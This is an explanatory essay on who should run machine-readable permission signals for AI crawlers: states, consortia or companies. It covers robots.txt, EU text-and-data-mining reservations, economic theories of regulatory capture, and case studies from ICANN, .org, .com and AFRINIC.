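# Who should run the machine-readable signals that tell AI systems what is permitted: states, consortia or companies

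## What are machine-readable permission signals, and what does it take to run them?

A machine-readable permission signal is a software-readable statement of what an automated system may or may not do with something, usually a web page but sometimes a photograph, a phone number or the record of a person's browsing. Website owners have published such signals since 1994, at first for search engines and now also for AI companies, whose crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically by following links) gather text and images for training AI models.

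A signal has no effect unless other people act on it. Someone has to define its terms, programmers have to write software that looks for it, and someone has to deal with those who ignore it. A steward is a body that defines, maintains or enforces a signal. Governments, groups of organisations and single companies all do some of this work for AI today, and they disagree about who should do it.

The owner of a regional newspaper's website might want people to find its articles through search engines but not want AI companies to train models on them.

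### What the owner writes

Website owners usually state such wishes in robots.txt, a text file that lists the pages automated visitors may fetch. Martijn Koster came up with the idea in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to the workshop paper *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it, and it worked as an informal standard for more than twenty years. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a proposed standard, RFC 9309. The standard's text, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, has four authors, including Koster and Illyes, and three of them gave Google as their address.

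The file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more "user-agent" lines that name crawlers and continues with rules, each of which allows or disallows a path, the part of a web address that follows the site's name. The newspaper might write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's name for its training crawler. The single slash covers every page, and the asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own, so this file turns GPTBot away and admits all other crawlers. If two rules match the same address, the crawler follows the longer, more specific one. If an "allow" rule and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, it follows the "allow" rule. An address that no rule matches is open, which makes robots.txt an opt-out system where use is permitted unless the owner states a refusal.

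Under the standard, a crawler may fetch anything on the site if the file is missing, but must treat the whole site as closed if the server breaks down. Crawlers should not normally rely on a saved copy of the file for more than 24 hours, so changes to the file should reach them within about a day. The protocol cannot recall pages they fetched before then.

These signals bind only crawlers that choose to follow them. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". They advise site owners who need protection to use a security measure such as a login, and warn that listing a private path in the file shows everyone where it is.

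### Whose decisions settle the result

The newspaper wants to allow search but not training, and robots.txt rules can only specify crawler names and paths. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, a proposal for a richer format, points out that a robots.txt rule cannot separate training from indexing or from fetching a page to answer a user's question. Robots.txt also has no field for a price, and the site has no way to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot really is GPTBot. The owner therefore has to translate purposes into a list of names. If the file disallows named training crawlers, a new one is still allowed by the wildcard rule. If it allows only named search engines, it also excludes new search engines, archives and researchers.

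Crawler operators choose those names and decide how to use the pages they fetch under each one. Some use one crawler for several purposes. According to Chowdhury, these mixed-use crawlers made more than 36 percent of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified in June 2026. Cloudflare's network sits in front of over a fifth of the web. The important mixed-use crawler for a newspaper is Google's, which serves both search and AI products. Chowdhury reports that Google's search engine supplies roughly 88 percent of referral traffic, so few publishers can risk blocking its crawler.

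Publishers asked an IETF working group on AI preferences for a way to stay in the search index while refusing AI uses. AI developers that also run search engines replied that they could not offer search without AI because ordinary search now relies on it so heavily. *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) describes this exchange. Keller co-edits the group's draft vocabulary.

On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features, such as the AI-written summaries above the results, without losing their place in ordinary search. The order also lets publishers refuse fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and gives Google nine months to comply, with a public compliance report every six months (陳, 2026, *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*). Google plans to offer the controls worldwide,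 according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). The control for AI search features is a setting in Search Console, Google's online dashboard for website owners (Maxwell, 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*). Google was still testing it in late July, according to *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (MediaPost, 2026). The newspaper therefore states some of its preferences in a public file and others through a setting on Google's own service.

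The company that carries the newspaper's traffic may also have chosen which crawlers to block. Cloudflare announced that, for every site joining from 15 September 2026, it would block training crawlers and AI agents (systems that act online for a person or firm) on pages with advertising unless the owner decides otherwise. It would treat a crawler with several purposes according to the most restricted one. This default could reduce a newspaper's search traffic if it blocked a search engine's crawler.

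Even then, the signal works only if the AI company reads the file and complies with it. The company may also find the article on another website whose owner copied it and whose robots.txt allows all crawlers.

### The European reservation

In the European Union, the newspaper's refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) creates a copyright exception that lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply where rightsholders have "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online. The preamble lists metadata and a website's terms and conditions among those means. Article 3 separately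 allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research, even where rightsholders have made a reservation. The EU's highest court has yet to decide whether AI training falls under Article 4. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wrote in November 2026 that as a rule it does, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, and he advised them not to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical, so the ruling may not settle the point.

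### Vocabulary, attachment and enforcement

Keller divides systems of this kind into three layers. The vocabulary defines the uses that a signal can allow or refuse. The attachment mechanism is the technical means of tying the signal to content. Enforcement is whatever makes people comply, and it depends on the law in each jurisdiction.

RFC 9309 in effect provides only one term, "fetch". The newspaper needs at least "search" and "AI training", and somebody must then decide how to classify an AI-written summary of search results. Several rival vocabularies now offer such terms.

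A rightsholder can lose a case because of vague wording, as the German photographer Robert Kneschke did in December 2025. He had sued LAION, a non-profit that built a public dataset of image links and captions for AI research, over a picture from a stock photo website whose terms prohibited scraping. The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg held that a reservation of rights is machine-readable only if a machine can interpret it well enough to exclude the content automatically, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains. The website's plain-language terms did not qualify, partly because they did not mention text and data mining by name. However, the court based its decision on the technology of 2021, and today's language models can read such terms. Two months earlier, a Danish court had accepted a plain-language prohibition on an ordinary web page, in a case that did not concern AI training.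 Until higher courts rule, a newspaper's terms page might therefore count as a valid refusal in Copenhagen but not in Hamburg. Kneschke's case is pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

A robots.txt rule applies to a web address, so it doesn't cover copies of an article posted elsewhere. Metadata in a photograph's file can stay with copies unless someone removes it. A server can also send a signal in a header, a line of technical information that accompanies each page. An owner who uses more than one of these methods can accidentally permit a use in one signal and refuse it in another. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter therefore tasks the working group with developing a method for reconciling conflicting signals, along with a vocabulary and ways of attaching it.

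The same charter excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, preference registries and the auditing of AI training from the group's scope. Others will have to do those jobs even if the group agrees on every definition.

### Signals, registries and trust lists

A signal on content needs no central list, because the crawler finds the statement where it finds the page. But whoever controls the server makes the statement, and that person often does not own the rights. For example, a freelance photographer whose picture illustrates an article cannot edit the newspaper's robots.txt.

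A registry is a maintained list that others consult, such as a list of names, phone numbers or works. The photographer could enter the picture once, and the refusal would then cover copies on any website. The entry might include a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture's content that lets software recognise copies. But someone has to maintain the list and check that the person making the entry owns the picture. A false entry could block uses that the real owner wants.

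A trust list is a registry of parties whose statements or signatures software will accept. The newspaper needs one when a visitor arrives under the name GPTBot, since any program can send that name. With digital signatures, the crawler's operator holds two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Software uses the secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from each message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. An IETF group is writing a standard, Web Bot Auth, for crawlers to sign their requests this way. Chowdhury notes that a signature on a declared purpose proves who made the declaration and that nobody altered it, but not that it is true. A signature also doesn't show which operators deserve admission, so the newspaper needs a policy for that and will probably borrow someone else's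 list.

An owner who does so becomes a relying party, which is a person or program that acts on a signal or a registry entry without checking the facts behind it. A crawler that skips every work on a register is also a relying party. Relying parties save a great deal of work, but when the steward makes a mistake, they act on it.

### The steward's tasks and who controls them

Running a signal or a registry involves at least seven tasks. For the newspaper's robots.txt file, they fall to different people.

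| Task | Who does it for the newspaper's robots.txt |
|---|---|
| Define the terms | The IETF for the format; each crawler's operator for its name and purposes |
| Record the entries | The site's owner, or a company that manages the file for the owner |
| Verify who may make them | Nobody, beyond control of the server |
| Publish them | The site's own server |
| Fund the system | Site owners and crawler operators, each paying their own costs |
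| Settle disputes | No body within the protocol; courts, where the law gives the signal force |
| Punish breaches | Courts and regulators, or a network company that blocks the crawler |

A state, a consortium or a company can control any of these tasks. In a state-run system, a public authority maintains the system itself or through a contractor it directly controls. In a consortium-run system, several organisations set the rules of the body in charge; this category includes non-profits and standards groups such as the IETF. In a company-run system, one firm can change the rules alone, even if others may use the system freely. For example, Cloudflare lets anyone copy its AI signals, but Keller classes them as vendor-controlled because Cloudflare alone decides what they contain.

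Few systems are run entirely by one type of organisation. In the British case, a public authority imposed the duty and receives the reports, a company builds and operates the switch, and publishers make the entries. It makes more sense to ask who controls each task than who owns the whole system.

All three models risk capture, in which a steward is steered toward one party's interests at the expense of those it exists to serve. This can happen without anyone's entry being changed. Suppose a search company persuades a standards group to define "search" so broadly that it includes AI-written summaries. The newspaper's file would not change, but every crawler that followed the new definition would read its "yes" to search as a "yes" to summaries. Publishers, in turn, could push for a refusal so broad that crawlers also skip uses that copyright law leaves open to researchers and libraries. Keller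 reports arguments of both kinds in the IETF group.

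## Why does it matter who runs a registry?

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) gives reasons to expect a registry's steward to side with the handful of AI companies, even though website owners number in the millions. Stigler was writing about governments, and he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. This argument, which became known as capture theory, doesn't cover registries run by companies or consortia, so comparing all three models also takes some theory about standards, ownership and non-profits.

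### Why small losses go unopposed

Suppose a steward is considering a rule that "search" includes AI-written summaries. Five AI companies would gain $20 million each, and ten million website owners would lose $15 each. The rule would do more harm than good, because the companies would gain $100 million in total and the owners would lose $150 million. But an owner who spends an afternoon reading the proposal has probably used more than $15 worth of time, while each company can send engineers and lawyers to every meeting for far less than $20 million.

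Even owners who care about the rule have a reason to leave the campaigning to others. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups around this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and summarized it in his dictionary entry *collective action* (2008). Members of a large group benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and no member can secure one alone. Small groups can use selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. If one of the five AI companies stopped paying for a joint campaign, the other four would notice.

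Stigler applied similar reasoning to elections. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, and cannot win office on the gratitude of people who each avoided a small loss. He also thought that industries would often rather control who may enter their market than receive cash, because new competitors would share in any subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A trust list could similarly protect established AI companies from competition if newcomers could not afford to meet its admission requirements.

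Stigler's statistical evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states, although the effect of road quality fits a public-interest explanation just as well. His results on when states began to license occupations were weaker, as he acknowledged. But veterinarians got licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where their customers were farmers with a shared interest in resisting it, which suggests that organised opponents matter. If the $150 million loss in the example fell on thirty publishers, each would lose $5 million and have good reason to fight.

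### What counts as evidence of capture

Stigler later recommended working out the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture much too easy to find. Almost every rule makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. To show capture, they require an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift. By this standard, capture hasn't been proven even at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider perhaps the best American candidate.

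Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak from strong capture. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off with it, whereas in strong capture the public would do better to abolish or replace it. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, so evidence of industry influence over a registry isn't enough to justify closing it. Capture can also be "corrosive", when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. A steward that never acted against crawlers that ignored its signal might fit this description, if the AI companies had worked for that result.

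A contributor to ProMarket's series on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article objects that regulators' own beliefs about the consequences of a rule almost always matter. An engineer on a standards committee might accept a broad definition of "search" simply because it seems easier to implement. AI companies can still influence that belief if they supply most of the information, but a decision they like doesn't by itself show that they have captured the committee.

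### Why one format tends to win

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Katz and Shapiro analysed products that become more useful to each user as more people use them. This property is now usually called a network effect. Permission signals are similar, because sending one is worthwhile only if crawlers read it.

Suppose a signal would be worth $10 a year to a website owner if every crawler obeyed it, and costs $5 a year to maintain. If crawlers with only a tenth of the traffic obey it, it is worth $1 and the owner won't maintain it. Suppose the largest crawler operator, with 60 percent of the traffic, reads format A while everyone else reads format B. Format A is worth $6 and format B is worth $4, which is less than it costs to maintain, so owners choose A. Other operators who want to know owners' wishes then have to read A as well, and B disappears. Economists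 call this tipping. The largest operator has in effect chosen the format, even if most owners and most operators preferred the other.

*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares this kind of market leadership, in which one party commits and others follow, with negotiation in a committee. The two can operate together, as when a standards group negotiates for years over a vocabulary that every member knows will fail unless the largest crawler operator reads it.

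Tipping is not inevitable. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) includes converters and "multi-homing", the use of several systems at once, among the ways to make products work together. If each format cost only $2 to maintain, the owner in the example would do best to publish both. Adding lines to a text file costs little, so rival vocabularies might coexist for a long time. Tipping is more likely among registries that charge fees or check identities.

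Once a format is widely adopted, it can be hard to replace. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that those who switch first bear a disproportionate share of incompatibility costs, which can keep an inferior standard in use. Owners who dislike a steward's changes to a widely used signal therefore cannot easily leave it one at a time.

Unlike telephone users, who gain when more people join the network, an AI company loses training material when it reads more refusals. The largest reader of permission signals may therefore prefer that no format becomes standard, unless a law or the threat of being blocked gives it a reason to read one.

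### What the owner of a registry can change

A registry is at risk from its owner as well as from outsiders, because the owner can run it badly for profit. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Their premise is that contracts are incomplete. A prison contract can specify meals and hours of training, but it can't list every situation in which a guard may use force. The prison's owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

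In their model, the manager of the service can make two kinds of effort. Effort *e* cuts costs by *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*, in ways the contract does not forbid. Effort *i* improves quality and produces a benefit *β(i)*, after subtracting the extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager keeps working until one more unit brings in exactly 1. In the table, a prime mark means the gain or damage from one more unit.

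| Who decides | Effort stops when, for cost-cutting | Effort stops when, for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | ½λ(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

A private owner keeps all the savings and ignores the damage, so the owner cuts costs too far. To earn anything from better quality, the owner must negotiate a higher price with the government, and the model assumes they split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for either change from the government, which takes the damage into account. But the government could replace the manager and lose only a fraction *λ* of the gain, so the manager receives just half of that fraction. Private provision therefore always costs less in this model, while its quality may be higher or lower.

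A registry's contract might require "accurate" entries without mentioning an identity check. Suppose dropping the check saves $4 per entry but costs relying parties $10 in errors. A private owner would drop it, leaving society $6 worse off per entry. A public manager would need an official's approval, and an official who counted the relying parties' losses would refuse. Hart and colleagues' basic model rules out damage larger than the saving, but they note that such cases are easy to analyse. If a government paid for the registry, it could offer the private owner between $4 and $10 per entry to keep the check, and both would gain. Thousands of scattered relying parties would struggle to make the same offer, for the reason Olson gave.

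Private ownership may still be better for society overall. Suppose improved fingerprint matching would be worth $12 per entry after running costs and would take $5 worth of effort to develop. The private owner would receive half the benefit, $6, and so would develop it. A public manager with *λ* at one half would receive only $3, less than the $5 of effort, and so would not. Society would gain $7 per entry from the improvement, slightly more than the $6 it loses from the missing check. If errors cost relying parties $12 instead of $10, the public registry would be better for society.

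Hart and colleagues had little data on whether contractors behave this way. In a Tennessee comparison they cite, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though differences in reporting may explain some of the gap. They also describe a New Jersey detention centre whose contractor broke its training obligations while the government agency did too little to enforce them. Even a well-written registry contract may achieve little if nobody checks that the operator follows it.

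Competition strengthens the case for private ownership when customers can judge quality and switch providers. Both are harder with registries, because those who rely on one may never learn that an entry was false, and network effects discourage them from using another.

The advantages of public ownership also depend on honest government. Hart and colleagues show that a corrupt politician may privatise too much, because a contract can fetch a larger bribe than a public job. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs may privatise too little.

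### Whether a non-profit solves the problem

A non-profit has no shareholders to collect the $4. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that non-profits arise where buyers cannot judge the quality of what they pay for, a problem he called contract failure. A non-profit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners, so its managers have less to gain from cheating. This seems to suit a registry, because the parties that rely on its entries take them on trust.

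But Hansmann added in a later reply to a critic that contract failure is much weaker for non-profits that sell services than for those that rely on donations. A registry would probably depend on fees. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* also separates non-profits that serve donors from those that serve their customers, and says the second kind solves a different problem. Many consortia resemble that second kind. Their members might willingly drop the identity check to lower their fees if the resulting errors harmed photographers outside the consortium.

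*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the usual comparison between what non-profit and for-profit managers would personally gain from cheating, and finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy. Non-profit status is therefore weak evidence that a registry is reliable. It means that no shareholders can claim the money saved by cheating, but it does not give those who rely on the registry a vote.

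### Four routes of capture

When the AI companies that a registry regulates share an interest, they can influence the rules of whoever runs it. Consortia are the most exposed, because companies can join their committees and write the rules themselves. In a state-run system, companies have to persuade officials and politicians, who also answer to voters. But industry influence over a state may do more harm, because a state can force everyone to follow the resulting rules.

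A government might remove a hostile newspaper's entries or keep a foreign company's crawler off a trust list. State-run registries are the most exposed to this interference. Hart and colleagues defend public control of the armed forces partly because a government can dismiss a disloyal general without waiting for a breach of contract, but the same power would let a minister dismiss an honest registrar.

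A company that owns a registry can offer careful checks and low fees until everyone depends on it, then cut back on the checks or raise the fees. This risk is greatest for company-run systems.

The largest implementer of a signal can influence it without a seat on the committee, because it can refuse to read any version it dislikes. Consortia are the most exposed to this pressure, since they usually cannot compel anyone to read their signals. A company that runs a signal is also exposed if another firm is the largest implementer.

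The historical cases can test these predictions. Safeguards such as outside audits may block any of the routes, so an operator's good behaviour under weak safeguards is the strongest evidence against a prediction.

| Route | Most exposed | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated industry | Consortium-run | Industry members repeatedly adopt and enforce rules that cost them money, without pressure from a law or a powerful outsider |
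| Government | State-run | Officials leave entries alone through political disputes, or governments interfere just as often with private registries |
| Owner | Company-run | A company keeps expensive checks after its users have lost any practical alternative |
| Largest implementer | Consortium-run | A signal spreads although its largest potential reader rejects it, or that reader voluntarily follows a rule it opposed |

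## What does the domain name system show about a non-profit registry with a public mandate?

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the end of 2025 it held 386.9 million names, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026). A non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates the system, but companies, governments and other non-profits run much of it. Its history is therefore relevant to most of the four routes of capture.

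### How a computer finds a name

When someone types example.org, their device sends the name to a resolver, a program that finds addresses for users and often belongs to their internet provider. Unless the resolver has a recent answer saved, it works through the name from right to left. It first queries a root server, which holds a copy of the root zone, the list of all top-level domains (endings such as .org, .com and .uk) and the servers responsible for each. The root server returns the addresses of .org's servers. Those direct the resolver to the servers that example.org's owner has chosen, which supply the website's address.

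| Level | Who holds it | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Root zone | ICANN decides the contents; Verisign, an American company, compiles the file; twelve organisations run the servers | Which top-level domains exist and who runs them |
| Top-level domain | A registry operator, such as Verisign for .com or a national body for a country code | The wholesale price, the rules and every name under that ending |
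| Single name | A registrar sells it to the owner | The registrar sets the retail price; the owner chooses the servers |

ICANN's work on the root zone is part of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function. The same staff hand out large blocks of internet addresses and keep lists of the technical terms used in IETF standards.

Anyone may set up a rival root. Resolver software comes with a list of root servers, and whoever runs a resolver can replace that list. But a rival would need most resolver operators to switch, and none of them has much reason to go first. In 2001 the company New.net sold names under about twenty endings of its own, but people could reach those names only if their internet provider cooperated or they installed extra software. Rival roots can also contradict each other. ICANN introduced .biz that year although a small alternative root already had a .biz,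 so the same name could lead to two different websites. Many resolvers now also check a digital signature on the root zone, and a rival would have to persuade their operators to trust its key instead of ICANN's.

### The American government's role until 2016

The US Department of Commerce recognised ICANN, then a new Californian non-profit, as the coordinator of the domain name system in 1998. It later gave ICANN a contract for the IANA function, but a US government official still had to approve every change to the root zone. Other governments disliked one country having the final say.

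In June 2005 ICANN's board agreed to negotiate with the company that wanted to run .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography. US conservative groups organised thousands of letters of protest, and in August a senior US Commerce Department official asked the board for a delay. ICANN's committee of government representatives also raised concerns. The board rejected the contract in 2006 and again in 2007. In 2010 an independent panel found, by two votes to one, that ICANN had failed to apply its own policy neutrally and fairly. The finding was advisory, but ICANN approved .xxx the following year, and the US government allowed it into the root despite having misgivings. The episode supports the prediction that governments will interfere where they can, although the US government never used its veto and other governments' objections may have mattered just as much.

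The Commerce Department let the contract lapse on 1 October 2016, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. In exchange, ICANN adopted bylaws that give new powers to five groups representing address registries, country-code operators, other domain-name interests, individual users and governments. Together they can reject budgets and remove directors, and four of the five can dismiss the whole board. Decisions by review panels like the one in the .xxx case became binding. ICANN remained a Californian corporation.

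### The attempt to sell .org

Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit, has run .org since 2003. Its parent, the non-profit Internet Society, won the contract in a competition that ICANN held in 2002. PIR took in nearly $95 million in 2018 and passed about half to the Internet Society.

In November 2019 the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. TechRadar reported the price as $1.135 billion, which the Internet Society wanted as an endowment. The sale would make PIR a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Earlier that year ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices. Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN, was advising Ethos and had registered the firm's domain name shortly before the cap was removed, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. The timing looked bad, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's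 standard for capture, because nobody has shown that Ethos's backers influenced the decision on the cap.

With more than 10.5 million .org names, a price rise of one dollar would have earned Ethos over $10 million a year and cost most owners a dollar each. Under Olson's theory, few people would fight so small a loss. But many .org owners were organisations with staff and members. The digital rights group EFF brought ICANN a petition from over 500 non-profits, and AP reported that opponents ranged from the Girl Scouts of the USA to the American Bible Society. They also feared censorship, since a registry operator can suspend any name under its ending. EFF pointed to the registry company Donuts, which the Ethos founder's previous firm had bought. In 2016 Donuts had agreed to suspend names without a court order when film studios accused them of copyright infringement.

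Ethos offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and user data. But PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, and ICANN's directors doubted that those members would be independent.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, supervised the state's non-profits, including ICANN. On 15 April 2020 he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval" and promised to take whatever action was necessary to protect non-profits. *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate* (Murphy, 2020) reports that he also criticised ICANN for lifting the price cap when over 3,000 public comments opposed the change and about six supported it.

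Under PIR's contract, a change of control needed ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. The board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) lists its reasons, including Ethos's inexperience, its secrecy about its investors, and the debt, which would have benefited the seller and the investors but not PIR. The directors also objected to the loss of PIR's non-profit duties. They wrote that Becerra's letter supported their decision but did not determine it. They voted two weeks after he threatened to act, so it is hard to know what they would have done without the letter.

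Non-profit status did little to protect .org in this case. One non-profit tried to sell the registry, and ICANN, another non-profit, had already lifted the price cap that would have limited the buyer's profits. ICANN could stop the sale because of a clause in a contract, and an elected official gave it a strong reason to use that clause. Stopping the sale did not restore the price cap.

### Monopoly profit from .com

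Verisign runs .com under agreements with ICANN and the Commerce Department, which kept its role in .com after 2016. Verisign may raise the wholesale price by up to 7 percent in each of the last four years of a six-year term. On 1 November 2026 the price rose by the maximum, from $10.26 to $10.97 a year. According to Domain Name Wire (2026), it could reach $13.42 by the end of the term, and Verisign's operating margin was 68 percent in 2025. There are more than 150 million .com names, so the extra 71 cents per name should bring in over $100 million a year.

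Owners of .com names can switch registrars, but every registrar pays Verisign the same wholesale price. An owner who leaves .com loses the name, along with the links and email addresses that depend on it. Another company might run .com for less, but Verisign's contract with ICANN entitles it to renewal unless it commits a serious breach.

ICANN has been a weak check on these prices. The Commerce Department froze the .com price at $7.85 in 2012 and agreed to lift the freeze in 2018. ICANN wrote the increases into its own contract in 2020, after receiving about 9,000 public comments, most of them hostile. Verisign also agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. ICANN seems to accept larger increases when the department does not set the limit. The rules for .net, which Verisign also runs, allow rises of 10 percent every year, and Verisign will raise the price by the full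 10 percent in March 2027 (Murphy 2026, *.net prices going up*). Over six years, the .com rule permits a total rise of 31 percent and the .net rule 77 percent.

This fits the prediction that a company will raise its fees once its users depend on it. But Verisign's service doesn't seem to have declined. Verisign says .com's servers have run without interruption since the 1990s. Hart and colleagues' argument about incomplete contracts may explain why. Anyone can measure whether a server answers, so a contract can require reliable service more easily than careful identity checks.

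### Ukraine's request to cut off Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains .ru and .рф, along with .su, left over from the Soviet Union. He also asked ICANN to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg and help revoke the certificates that let browsers verify Russian websites (Fedorov, 2022). He argued that these measures would hinder propaganda and lead people to reliable information. He planned to ask RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' internet addresses.

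ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, declined Ukraine's request. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*, he replied that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its policies did not let it act unilaterally. He added that its mission did not include restricting access to parts of the internet "regardless of the provocations". RIPE NCC also took a neutral position, according to CircleID.

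Revoking .ru would have cut off independent Russian journalists and ordinary email users as well as state media. It might also have had the least effect inside Russia, where a 2019 law provides for a national domain name system that providers could have used instead. But neutrality also keeps names working for a government that is waging a war of aggression.

ICANN's refusal is only weak evidence against the prediction that governments will interfere, because Ukraine had no power over ICANN. American courts do have that power. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked the courts to seize Iran's domain, .ir, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2016. The US government had sided with ICANN. Nobody knows how ICANN would respond if the US government itself demanded the removal of a country's domain.

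### How one member paralysed AFRINIC

ICANN's IANA staff distribute internet addresses through five regional registries, which record who may use them. AFRINIC, a non-profit company in Mauritius, has been the registry for Africa since 2005, and its members are mostly network operators. IPv4 addresses, the older type, are scarce, so holders can make money by leasing them out.

From 2013 onward, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the entrepreneur Lu Heng, which leased addresses to Chinese firms. When AFRINIC tried to reclaim the addresses in 2021, Cloud Innovation blocked it in court. Its lawsuits froze AFRINIC's bank accounts and stopped board elections, leaving the registry without a board from 2022. A court put AFRINIC into receivership in 2023. In Tanaka's (2026) view, Cloud Innovation's use of the Mauritian courts amounted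 to holding the registry hostage.

AFRINIC may be partly to blame for its troubles. The Internet Governance Project (2025) calls Cloud Innovation's tactics unethical but says AFRINIC was just as destructive in trying to "kill a business" over where its addresses were used. Corruption inside AFRINIC had also damaged trust before the lawsuits began.

Members elected a board in September 2025, after the receiver annulled an election in June. By then Cloud Innovation had asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC. The government of Mauritius responded by making AFRINIC a "declared company", which opens it to official investigation. In March 2026 AFRINIC told its members that the litigation had cost millions of dollars and that Cloud Innovation was also challenging the board's election and new address allocations.

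The court let ICANN join the dissolution case on 14 May 2026 (AFRINIC, 2026). The petition should return to court in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. That date comes from an unnamed judge, and no published order confirms it.

Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC now disagree over who is a member of AFRINIC. On 9 October 2026 the Mauritian companies registry listed Cloud Innovation as a member under company law, a status that can carry the right to vote on directors. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC cites an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as only a holder of addresses. The receiver demanded on 29 October that the companies registry remove the entry, according to Nkosi (2026) in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*. Williams (2026)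 reports in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member* that the dispute was still open on 6 December.

AFRINIC still allocates addresses. Its board needed the receiver's consent to appoint a new chief executive, who will start on 1 January 2027 (Domain Brief, *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*).

Cloud Innovation stopped AFRINIC from enforcing its rules without having to win over the registry's board, because it could afford to keep suing. None of the four routes of capture quite describes this. In response to the paralysis, Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, proposed a council of regulators to supervise AFRINIC. ICANN had signed a cooperation agreement with the alliance. The Internet Governance Project expects such a council to make AFRINIC less stable and more political.

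### What carries over to AI permission signals

Two people cannot both own example.org, and two networks cannot both use the same public address without causing confusion. Someone therefore has to keep a single authoritative list, which makes a bad operator very hard to escape. Permissions do not need a single list, because a photographer can enter the same refusal in three registries, and a crawler can read all three and follow the strictest entry. If a lawsuit stopped one registry from operating, another could copy its entries and carry on. Network effects may still favour one large registry.

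Some parts of a permission system need unique names. If two companies both called their crawler GPTBot, a newspaper's robots.txt rule for that name would be ambiguous. A term such as "search" also needs a single definition within each vocabulary. The lists of crawler names and terms would be short, and IANA already keeps many similar lists for the IETF without much controversy.

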